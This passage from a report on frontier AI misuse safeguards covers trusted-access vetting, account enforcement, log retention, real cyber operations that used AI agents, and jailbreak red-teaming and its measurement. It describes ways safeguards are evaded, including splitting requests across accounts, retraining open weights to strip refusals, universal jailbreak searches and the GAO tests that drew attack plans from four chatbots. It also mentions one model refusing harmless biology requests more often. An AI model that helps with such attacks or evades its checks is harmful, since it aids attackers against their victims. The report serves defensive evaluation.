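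Anthropic has since replaced individual invitations with applications. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through its Cyber Verification Program or its Life Sciences Verification Program. The cyber programme also unlocks capabilities in the less powerful Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

### Misuse of trusted accounts

Vetting can establish that an applicant is a real security company, but not that every employee is honest or that nobody will steal a password. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes stolen trusted accounts and approved users who go beyond their permitted work.

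The risk grows with the number of participants. Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing by about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. Suppose each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance per year of an intruder gaining access to the model through its account, and that these events were independent. The chance of at least one such intrusion in a year would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 78%

The 1% figure is invented, but the calculation shows why a large programme cannot rely on vetting alone. Since September 2026, OpenAI has required individual Daybreak users to log in with hardware security keys, which are physical devices, so a stolen password is not enough to get in. Other software sends requests to a model through an interface called an API. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts API requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

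A good professional record is imperfect evidence that an applicant can be trusted. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a criminal who broke into two companies and extorted them, and who claimed to have received legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from the same companies for reporting flaws. If the claim is true, an applicant could have a genuine history of helping companies and still be an attacker.

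### Enforcement against accounts

Most people never apply for trusted access, so developers also look for signs of misuse among ordinary accounts. OpenAI considers whether a user shows malicious intent or moves step by step towards a harmful result. It looks for repeated attempts to build exploits, large-scale searches for vulnerabilities and, in biology, repeated attempts to get practical instructions that its policy forbids.

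After reviewing an account, OpenAI can choose a response that fits its level of concern. It can suspend or ban the user, or it might take a milder step, such as applying Astra's stricter refusals, examining more of the user's past conversations when it checks new ones, or cutting off only the advanced biology or cyber capabilities.

These intermediate measures are useful because legitimate research can look like misuse, and OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" for dual-use work. If OpenAI flags a researcher by mistake, stricter refusals inconvenience them, while a ban could stop their work.

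Enforcement is harder when a company builds its own product on OpenAI's API. Thousands of people might use that product through one account, and suspending the account because of a single attacker would cut off everyone else. OpenAI therefore lets the company attach to each request a safety identifier for the end user who sent it. OpenAI can then restrict that user without shutting down the product. This works only if companies supply the identifiers and make it hard for restricted users to return under new ones.

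### Misuse spread across sessions and accounts

Attackers can avoid these measures by dividing their work among several accounts. Suppose a developer reviews any account that makes five suspicious requests in a month. An attacker who spreads twenty such requests evenly over five accounts will make only four from each and trigger no review.

To detect this, a developer has to connect requests made at different times and from different accounts, so it must keep them for a while. But many business customers had agreements for zero data retention, under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* ended this arrangement for Mythos-class models, including Fable, on June 9, 2026. Anthropic now keeps prompts and answers for 30 days by default. Individual subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already retained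 their data.

Anthropic gives the example of attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. A system that checks each request separately may miss the pattern. Espionage and extortion campaigns may also go unnoticed unless a classifier examines many requests together.

The drawback for privacy is that Anthropic holds sensitive business information it would otherwise have discarded. Anthropic lets only a small set of approved reviewers read conversations, and only in certain circumstances, such as when an automated system has flagged one. It records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it, and it promises not to train models on the data.

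These protections did not satisfy many companies in regulated industries. Some have strict rules about who may see privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety, and letting another company store their data can mean notifying their own customers and changing contracts. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative that lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of activity for signs of misuse or stolen credentials, and send any warnings to the customer.

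This keeps the information private but shifts much of the responsibility to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer must now provide staff to handle the warnings. A large bank may do this well, but a smaller company might respond too slowly, and a dishonest one could ignore the warnings.

OpenAI has developed a similar system, Private Safety Processing. It looks for patterns across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal without revealing the prompts or answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI expects customers to have set it up if they use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention.

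While its own system was unfinished, Anthropic temporarily let eligible customers of the Cyber Verification Program who already had zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. As a result, some of the people with the fewest restrictions on what they could ask were also exempt from the retention that Anthropic considers necessary for detecting complex misuse. Anthropic had vetted these organisations, but vetting does not show whether an account has been stolen.

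### What monitoring has caught

Developers publish reports on the misuse they discover. In June 2026, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only cases with enough detail for a thorough study. It found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One involved a Russian-speaking operator whom Anthropic connects to Midnight Blizzard, a known espionage group. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government or involved in making military drones. AI agents checked whether security products detected the operator's malicious software and, if so, rebuilt it until they no longer did. This weakened a traditional defence, because attackers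 normally have to spend time replacing tools that have been identified.

Anthropic also found criminals it suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. After breaking into one software provider, they extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one part of that operation, they collected login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

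The ShinyHunters case also shows how attackers can exploit other people's accounts. The attackers stole an organisation's API keys, the codes that give software access to an AI model, from its software suppliers. They then used one key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. This activity would at first have looked to the model's developer like a legitimate customer's.

CyberScoop describes another case from the same report, in which Chinese undergraduates ran an operation to produce exploits. Anthropic concludes that AI has greatly reduced the advantage of large, state-backed groups over individuals. If so, the sophistication of an attack is now a poor guide to who is responsible, and developers cannot limit their attention to accounts that show signs of expertise.

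Anthropic stopped these operations and shared information with the authorities where appropriate, but in several cases the attackers had already stolen large amounts of data. The reports cannot show how much misuse goes unnoticed. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and credits the models' safeguards with greatly reducing what attackers could do. This is encouraging, but Fable had been public for less than three months of the period, and attackers may have preferred models with fewer restrictions.

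A single developer often sees only part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model, and says that attackers may choose different models for different stages of their work. Banning an operator from one service may slow the operation without ending it.

### Resold access and open-weight models

Attackers can also avoid the developer's checks. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agency explained that attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

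A reseller buys or steals access to a hosted model and sells it to others. The developer can still monitor the requests and suspend the account, but its identity checks cover the account holder rather than the people using the model. One account may also carry the traffic of many unrelated attackers, which makes it harder to recognise any one campaign.

Open-weight models present a more fundamental problem because people run their parameters, or weights, on their own computers, so the developer never sees the requests. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported in July that open-weight models were approaching the cyber capabilities of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Underground markets were also selling jailbroken models and AI-powered hacking services.

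AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the National Cyber Security Centre found that the attackers exploited known kinds of weakness and that their tools did nothing a typical attacker could not do without them. Such attacks do not require the best model, so restricting access to Astra or Mythos does little to prevent them. The restrictions matter more for tasks that only the most capable models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems.

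Downloading a model removes some safeguards completely and leaves others open to alteration.

| Safeguard | What happens after someone downloads the model |
|---|---|
| Identity checks and trusted access | They no longer apply to that copy. |
| Account suspension and data retention | The developer has no account to suspend and receives no records. |
| Separate classifiers | The person running the model can leave them out. |
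| Refusal training | It remains in the model, but further training can remove it. |
| Filtered training data | The model still lacks the missing knowledge unless someone supplies it. |
| Training to resist alteration | It remains, and may make harmful retraining slower or more expensive. |

Further training can greatly change what a model refuses to do. OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, and it completes nearly all the advanced cyber requests, whereas Sol refused nearly all of them even without its external cyber checks. OpenAI has far more expertise and computing power than most attackers, and it was also trying to improve the model's skills. Still, the result shows that a model can have a dangerous ability while refusing almost every request to use it. Someone with the weights of such a model could try to train it to comply.

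Developers can filter training data to try to prevent a model from learning a dangerous capability. They might, for example, remove detailed papers on making pathogens more dangerous. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that the model never learned, but an attacker could retrain the model on the missing papers or include them in a prompt.

Filtering is also difficult when a dangerous skill builds on useful ones. Finding vulnerabilities requires a good understanding of ordinary software, so a developer could not remove everything relevant without making the model worse at programming. Biology may pose a similar problem. Anthropic tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a task relevant to both gene therapy and the design of dangerous viruses. Its Mythos-class models outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic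 had not explicitly trained them for the task. The result suggests that removing only the most obviously dangerous documents may not be enough, but it does not show that filtering would fail, because the models may have learned from related material.

Developers can also try to train a model so that harmful retraining either fails or damages the model's general abilities. An attacker who has a copy of the weights can make any number of attempts in private, keep the copy for years, and use methods that did not exist when the model was released. A realistic test must therefore measure how much data and computing power it takes to restore the dangerous ability, as well as whether the model resists harmful prompts. The developer has to run these tests before release because it cannot withdraw the weights afterwards.

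## How red-teamers search for weaknesses and measure them

Developers also red-team the complete system, because separate tests of each layer can miss weaknesses that the layers share. Human experts and automated attackers try to get forbidden help from the model, and the developer fixes the weaknesses they find. OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of how it did this for its cyber safeguards, first for the GPT-5.6 models and then for GPT-6 Astra.

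### Choosing what to test

A campaign starts with a threat scenario, because testers cannot check every possible misuse. For each of its cyber scenarios, such as disrupting industrial controls, OpenAI considers whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, money or effort an attacker would need to find vulnerabilities, build reliable exploits and sustain an intrusion. For biology, OpenAI developed three detailed scenarios, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It keeps these secret because they could help a real attacker, but it showed them to selected outside experts for feedback.

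Testers then need a list of prohibited tasks that represents the whole scenario. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, recommend including tasks from every stage of an attack, in the proportions a real attacker would need. If the list covered only the stage that the classifiers handle best, the results would make the safeguards look stronger than they are. The people who build the safeguards should not see the list, since they might tune the safeguards to it. A developer can substitute safer tasks for those that are too dangerous to show to testers, but it must justify the substitution, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards as thoroughly on the substitutes as on the real tasks.

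OpenAI takes many of its cyber tasks from CyberGym and ExploitBench, two benchmarks in which a model works as an agent over many steps. It screens jailbreaks before running these long tests. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak from an outside tester first had to get the model to give forbidden answers to several shorter examples.

### Levels of access

What testers find depends partly on what the developer lets them see.

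| Level of access | What the tester sees | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The model's answer, or a refusal | Any customer |
| Grey-box | Also which layer blocked the request, and sometimes that layer's reasoning and rules | Private red-teaming organisations and UK AISI |
| Internal | Also the model's own reasoning and the developer's internal safeguard policies | Much of OpenAI's own red-teaming of Astra |

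Grey-box access varies. The private organisations that tested Astra learned at which stage the system had blocked them. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI also let testers read how its safety reasoner decided whether to block an answer, and it gave UK AISI the exact wording of its policies. In 2025, UK AISI tested biology safeguards using unreleased prototypes and "helpful-only" models, from which OpenAI had removed certain guardrails. It also had access to OpenAI's internal safety monitoring models, according to CyberScoop. Testers can use a helpful-only model's answers as a baseline, because they show how much help a completely successful jailbreak could provide.

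Testers with more access find more weaknesses because they can learn why an attempt failed. An ordinary user who receives a refusal often cannot tell whether the model's training or a separate classifier caused it, so the next attempt is partly a guess. Suppose a system has three layers, and each independently lets through one in 20 variations of a request. Someone who sees only the final result would need 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 attempts on average to get past all three. A tester who could solve each layer separately and then combine the solutions would need about 60. Real layers cannot be isolated this easily, but the example shows how much feedback can help.

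When testers find a jailbreak using internal access, they prove that a weakness exists, but not how long an ordinary attacker would take to find it, or whether one ever would. A failed search is stronger evidence of security when the testers had extensive access. Even then, attackers may outnumber the testers, work for longer and share what they learn. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it without any special access.

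Clymer and colleagues recommend giving red-teamers at least the resources and information that real attackers would have, including other AI models, a cash budget and access to jailbreaks sold on black markets.

The timing of access also matters. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving government testers access at several stages of development. Testers who receive a model only after launch can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before the public uses the model, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out.

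### Human experts and automated attackers

Four private red-teaming organisations began testing GPT-5.6 on June 3, 2026, and continued for more than a month. OpenAI has worked with such organisations over many launches, so their testers already know its policies and can build on earlier attacks.

Red-teamers also need a reason to try hard. One who owns shares in the developer might profit from a quick release, and one on a flat wage might get bored and stop looking for new attacks. Clymer and colleagues recommend that the developer hire contractors with no stake in the release, pay them bonuses for successful attacks, and replace those who perform much worse than their peers. They also recommend a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, to bring in people with different ideas.

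Automated attackers can try many more variations than people can. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI combined several search methods, including reinforcement learning, and spent over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU-hours looking for universal jailbreaks. The A100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip used for AI, and 1,000 of them would take about a month to do this much computing.

OpenAI reported about 200,000 GPU-hours for one measured part of its testing of Astra. This does not mean that it tested Astra less, because the figure covers only the computing needed to run Astra itself and leaves out the attacking models and the rest of the campaign. OpenAI's attackers have also become more efficient, so they get more done with each hour of computing.

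These figures show how much searching OpenAI did, but not what share of the possible attacks the search covered. People can find attacks that a large automated search misses, and UK AISI's testers also found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, often within hours. UK AISI reported in February 2026 that automated methods can find universal jailbreaks using only a system's responses, so outsiders can automate their searches too.

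### Reproduction, repair and retesting

When testers find a jailbreak, they send OpenAI a record of the attack so that the company can reproduce the result. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a single success could be a fluke. OpenAI then changes the safeguards and tries the attack again.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured the best universal jailbreak from its automated search on CyberGym:

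| Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No jailbreak, blocking off | 83.6% |
| Jailbreak, blocking off | 83.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, before repair | 10.0% |
| Jailbreak, blocking on, after repair | 0% |

The jailbreak hardly reduced the model's abilities, but the safeguards still stopped most of the tasks. Each task could involve hundreds of interactions with other software, and the attacker had to get past the safeguards throughout. The repair then stopped this attack completely in OpenAI's test.

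A repair may block the reported attack but not a slightly different one. When OpenAI tested Astra, it tried jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, systematic variations on them, and new techniques. Retrying old attacks is a form of regression testing, which checks that a later change has not undone an earlier repair. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench. However, OpenAI found new jailbreaks that obtained help with exploit development, so it made further repairs.

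Rapid repairs to safeguards are difficult to represent in a test. In a hypothetical example from Clymer and colleagues, a developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. A red-teamer with a universal jailbreak could finish all the test tasks before the next repair, whereas a real attacker might benefit from only a few answers a day because the rest of the work happens away from the computer. The researchers would therefore repair the test system after every three completed tasks or every 24 hours, whichever came first.

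### Measuring the strength of safeguards

The simplest measure is the refusal rate on a fixed set of harmful requests. It is easy to calculate and compare across models, but it depends heavily on the choice of requests. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts in one such set, but OpenAI's attacking models had created those prompts to defeat earlier OpenAI models. A fixed set also becomes less informative as developers train their models against similar attacks.

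An adaptive test is closer to a real attack because the attacker reads each answer and changes strategy. The defence succeeds only if it withstands all *n* attempts. OpenAI reports results for different values of *n*, since a model that resists a few attempts may not resist many. Its published test covers the model without the classifiers, so it measures only one layer of protection.

Testers can also count the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak. UK AISI uses this measure, and by late 2025 its red-teamers needed more hours than before, according to CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance*. The result depends on the experts' skill and access, and on how the hours are divided. One expert with a thousand hours can develop a more complex attack than a thousand people with an hour each, who may all try the same obvious ideas.

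Clymer and colleagues would plot how many prohibited tasks each red-teamer has completed against the time spent evading the safeguards, rather than record only the time to the first success. A red-teamer who relies on narrow jailbreaks progresses slowly throughout, while one who finds a universal jailbreak may complete no tasks for weeks and then complete them all in a day. The researchers would score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model would give.

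When a red-teamer's activity would have led to an account ban, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead of banning them, because constant bans would leave little time to look for jailbreaks. A different team estimates the penalty by trying to get past the identity checks that stop banned users from opening new accounts.

The final measure is how capable the model remains after the jailbreak, because a jailbreak that gets past every safeguard is much less useful to an attacker if the model can no longer do the work. In OpenAI's CyberGym test, the model lost almost no capability, whereas the disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested made Claude Opus 4 much less capable.

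### Why repeated attempts matter

Suppose each attempt has probability *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent. The probability that the defence survives *n* attempts is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of breaking the defence, the defence has a 37% chance of withstanding 100 attempts and a 0.7% chance of withstanding 500. To have a 90% chance of withstanding 500, it would need to reduce the success rate per attempt to about 0.02%, or one in 4,700.

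Independence means that the result of one attempt does not change the chance that the next will succeed. Real attempts are often not independent. If 1% of techniques always worked and the rest never did, someone who chose one at random and repeated it 100 times would fail 99% of the time, so the formula would greatly underestimate the defence. The formula can also overestimate the defence, because a skilled attacker learns from each failure and becomes more likely to succeed. Account bans and repairs push the formula back towards underestimating the defence, because they limit the number of attempts or make later ones less likely to work.

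The same arithmetic favours the defender when an attack takes many steps. Suppose a jailbreak has a 99% chance of evading detection at each step, a task requires 300 steps, and a single block ends the task. If the steps are independent, the attacker finishes about 5% of the time.

The number of attempts limits what testers can conclude when every attack fails. If the true success rate were 1%, there would still be about a 5% chance that 300 independent attempts would all fail. A result of 0% therefore doesn't rule out a small weakness, which could still be important, especially if thousands of people later try to find it.

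### From test results to a claim about risk

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers take five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. Some prevent a user from getting harmful help, some keep dangerous people from using the system, and others keep the protections effective over time.
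3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, using outside experts to produce or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can appear after release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why.

UK AISI also recommends showing the final justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version of it, with sensitive details removed if necessary.

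The fifth step is the hardest because a developer might know that experts need 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak without knowing whether 40 hours is enough. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents May 2025 work by Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at UK AISI, as one way to connect such results to a decision about release.

A safety case is a form of argument that the British nuclear industry introduced in 1965. According to UK AISI, it needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the evidence to the claim. In one example, the claim is that an AI assistant with safeguards does not increase expected harm by more than a chosen amount. The attackers in this example are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need to work for at least two weeks to cause large-scale harm.

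The researchers estimate the risk from these attackers as follows:

Risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the average damage from a successful one, and *p(t)* the chance of success after working for time *t*. The function *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to work, and the integral averages the chance of success over all attackers. To find the uplift, the developer calculates the risk with the safeguarded assistant and subtracts the risk without any assistant.

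Red-teaming results affect the calculation through *p(t)*. The researchers assume that an attacker would ask the safeguarded assistant the same questions as an unprotected one, but would lose time evading the safeguards. If the unprotected assistant would give an attacker a certain chance of success after 30 days, and evasion takes another 30, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance, and some attackers will have given up by then.

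For example, suppose 20 novices attempt an attack each year, and each one who works for long enough has a 5% chance of success. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Situation | Days needed | Attackers who persist | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 120 | 2% | 0.02 |
| Unprotected assistant | 30 | 40% | 0.40 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 60 | 10% | 0.10 |

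The safeguards prevent three-quarters of the successes that the unprotected assistant would allow. The safeguarded assistant still adds 0.08 expected successes per year, and the developer must decide whether that is acceptable.

The safety case also requires red-teamers to keep testing after release. If the estimated risk is heading above the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. With their example settings, attackers still needed time to carry out their plans, so the risk took three months to cross the limit, which left enough time for the one-month response.

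### Where the argument could fail

The estimate depends on facts that red-teaming cannot measure. If 30% rather than 10% of attackers in the example would persist for 60 days, the assistant would add 0.28 expected successes per year instead of 0.08, even though the safeguards and test results would be the same. There is little direct evidence about how long people planning mass harm would keep trying, and Clymer and colleagues describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can make cautious assumptions, but if it is too cautious, it may restrict useful models for little benefit.

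Attackers can also help one another. The researchers assume that attempts are independent, but calculating the average does not require this, because the attackers' chances of success can be added up even when they are related. A published jailbreak is a larger problem because it can raise everyone's chances at once. In the example, if it cut the time needed for evasion to almost nothing, expected successes would rise from 0.10 to 0.40 per year. News of the jailbreak might also encourage more people to try, but the simulation assumes that the number of attempts stays the same.

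Red-teamers may be a poor substitute for real attackers. An argument that they outperform novices would not cover the well-resourced groups in OpenAI's scenarios for Astra, which are harder to outperform. The choice of attacks could also make tests misleading, as UK AISI reported in a November 2026 case study of monitoring systems.

A list of tasks may also miss an important route to harm, especially in cybersecurity, which has many such routes. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are unusually easy or close to legitimate work, because attackers who cannot get help with these probably cannot get help with more obviously harmful ones. The developer would need evidence that this holds for its own safeguards, since a classifier might be particularly weak in an area that the list leaves out.

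The argument is weakest for attacks that happen quickly. A month may be enough time to respond to someone who needs many more months to make a biological weapon, but it would not have been enough in the ShinyHunters case, where one wave of thefts took less than two days. If a few answers or a single exploit can cause severe harm, that harm may occur before the developer notices the jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues leave such attacks as an open problem.

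## What tests of recent models have found

Recent tests of frontier models have produced seemingly contradictory results, mostly because the testers had different goals and methods. UK AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it has attacked, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried 1,500 attacks on each of these models in the summer of 2026 and found no universal jailbreaks.

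### Uneven progress up to 2025

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems. The jailbreaks the institute's testers found reduced the models' capabilities only slightly, and the jailbroken models answered forbidden questions about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

The time needed to find a jailbreak rose sharply for some models. UK AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took ten minutes to get past the first system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. Getting past the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours and required a new technique. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

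This 40-fold increase comes from comparing only two systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. The UK government presented it as a change "between model generations", which suggests a general trend. UK AISI was more cautious, noting that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of misuse one compares. The test measured whether the models complied, but a compliant answer may still be wrong, or too technical for a novice to use.

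Protection varies greatly by type of harm, even within one model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of UK AISI describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. He adds that a model can therefore look robust in its system card even though users can post harmful answers from it soon after release.

UK AISI suggests two reasons for this gap. Developers design some monitoring systems to detect only one kind of misuse, which leaves weaker safeguards against other kinds. Some subjects also have fewer legitimate uses, so developers can block requests about them without turning away many ordinary users. Safeguards were uneven even within a single area, and models answered some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

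Safeguards differ just as much between companies. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some systems, while others released at around the same time resisted specialists' attacks for many hours. UK AISI attributes this mostly to how much each company invests in safeguards and which of its models it chooses to protect most strongly.

UK AISI found little sign that more capable models recognise attacks more easily. Models' scores on a test of difficult science questions accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks from a public competition succeeded against them. A more capable model can even be easier to attack if the developer does not improve the other safeguards to match. For example, an attacker might communicate with the model in a language or code that a weaker monitoring system does not understand.

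### From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards in six hours. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but UK AISI could not verify the final repair. The six hours cannot be compared directly with the seven hours from the earlier biology test, because the attacks had different targets and faced different safeguards.

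OpenAI also ran its own adaptive jailbreak test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company adopted this test shortly before releasing GPT-5.4, in place of an easier benchmark. A model's score on the old benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on the new one.

Before GPT-5.6 launched in July, UK AISI's testers had grey-box access and found a universal jailbreak in every round of testing. This suggests that fixing one jailbreak left other ways past the safeguards.

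For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into the model's own refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%. This is a large improvement in one layer of protection, at least against the attacks in those tests.

Four private red-teaming teams also attacked Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met the criteria for success. OpenAI's researchers, many of whom had more internal access, did find some. The private teams' failure is evidence that Astra's jailbreaks were hard to find.

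Astra's stronger protection also hindered legitimate biologists. SecureBio and OpenAI both found that harmless biology requests failed more often with Astra than with Sol. Across a broad set of difficult requests from ordinary use and human red-teaming, OpenAI described Astra as better than Sol both at handling unsafe requests and at avoiding needless refusals. Astra may therefore have improved on both counts overall while becoming more restrictive with biologists.

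### One set of attacks on four companies' models

Developers usually test their own models in their own ways, which makes it difficult to compare companies. FAR.AI tried to solve this by using the same attacks on models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the tests, which ran in late June and July.

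The researchers collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, public code and online forums. Attackers often combine techniques, and these 67 can form more than 100 million valid combinations. The researchers tested 1,000 combinations chosen largely at random and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer, who relied on a general sense of what works and did not tailor the attacks to any one model.

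They also prepared 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half stated a harmful aim openly, and the other half were technical questions whose answers would have little legitimate use. Outside experts reviewed the technical questions. The researchers tried to leave out requests that would seem ordinary if the user omitted the motive, because a model might reasonably answer those.

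Testing every attack on every request would have been too expensive, so the researchers worked in three stages:

1. They tried each attack on eight requests from each area. An attack advanced in a given area if it succeeded on at least half.
2. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests from that area, again requiring success on at least half.
3. They tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the area. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

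The differences between companies were very large.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Probably over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Probably over $14,000, if one exists |

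The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The announcement also describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every area. Under the technical report's definition, an attack needed to work in only one area, and most of the attacks found by random search did not work across several areas.

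The expert's attacks were much more likely than the random ones to be universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal jailbreaks, compared with about 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and about 2%. The expert's attacks tended to succeed in the same areas as the random ones, so Timm and colleagues concluded that the expert was exploiting the same weaknesses more effectively. A developer could therefore find many of a model's worst weaknesses with a cheap automated search.

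The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also withstood all the attacks. Anthropic and OpenAI had each worked for more than a year on improving layered safeguards, and Timm and colleagues think this explains the models' results. UK AISI had reached a similar view about investment before these models existed. The explanation fits both sets of results, but neither group ran an experiment that separates the effect of the extra layers from other differences between the companies.

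### How much the zeros prove

A model could have many universal jailbreaks even if this test found none. If 0.3% of the more than 100 million possible combinations worked, the model would have at least 300,000 working jailbreaks, but there would still be about a 5% chance that 1,000 random combinations would all fail. The expert's 500 failed attempts make that many jailbreaks less likely but do not rule them out.

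The attacks were also less flexible than a determined person's would be. Some included a second message, but the researchers wrote it in advance and sent it regardless of the model's answer. They left out methods that repeatedly adjust an attack in response to the target, because these cost much more to run. Such methods can be especially effective against well-defended models, so the test omitted the attacks most likely to succeed against Fable 5 and Sol.

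The automated grading was another source of error. To count as a success, an answer had to be helpful and relevant, and contain enough of the harmful details on a list prepared for that request. The researchers compared the grades with human judgments of 600 answers. The automated grader wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes.

In biology, the system missed about a third of the successes. If it missed a third for every attack, even a jailbreak that worked on all 72 biology requests would score only about 67%, below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The misses were probably not spread so evenly, and expert attacks did pass the threshold in biology on the older Grok 4.3. Still, the finding that Grok 4.5 had no universal biology jailbreaks is weaker evidence than it appears.

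Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker. They cite recent research suggesting that jailbreaks reduce the abilities of advanced models less than they once did. Even so, their counts measure how easily a model complies, and a model with weak safeguards might be less able to help an attacker.

One of FAR.AI's main arguments, that attackers can "shop around" for a model with weak safeguards, is weaker for tasks that only the best-protected models can do. UK AISI makes the related point that strong safeguards on the most capable models can give defenders time to prepare before other developers build equally capable models more cheaply.

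### Covert tests by the Government Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, acted as a malicious user might and tried to obtain a complete attack plan. Senator Maggie Hassan had requested the study, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is dated October 16 and was released on November 18.

In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators tested the four most-used AI platforms (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) once each. They randomly assigned two platforms to a scenario involving a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one involving an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm.

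All four platforms produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. The plans included targets and methods, and three gave an exact date or a season for the attack.

GAO judged the plans itself, with help from outside experts. They first decided which parts of the plans they could check safely, so they did not test them by carrying out an attack. GAO then compared the plans with other research, observed locations and interviewed specialists. The specialists included the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

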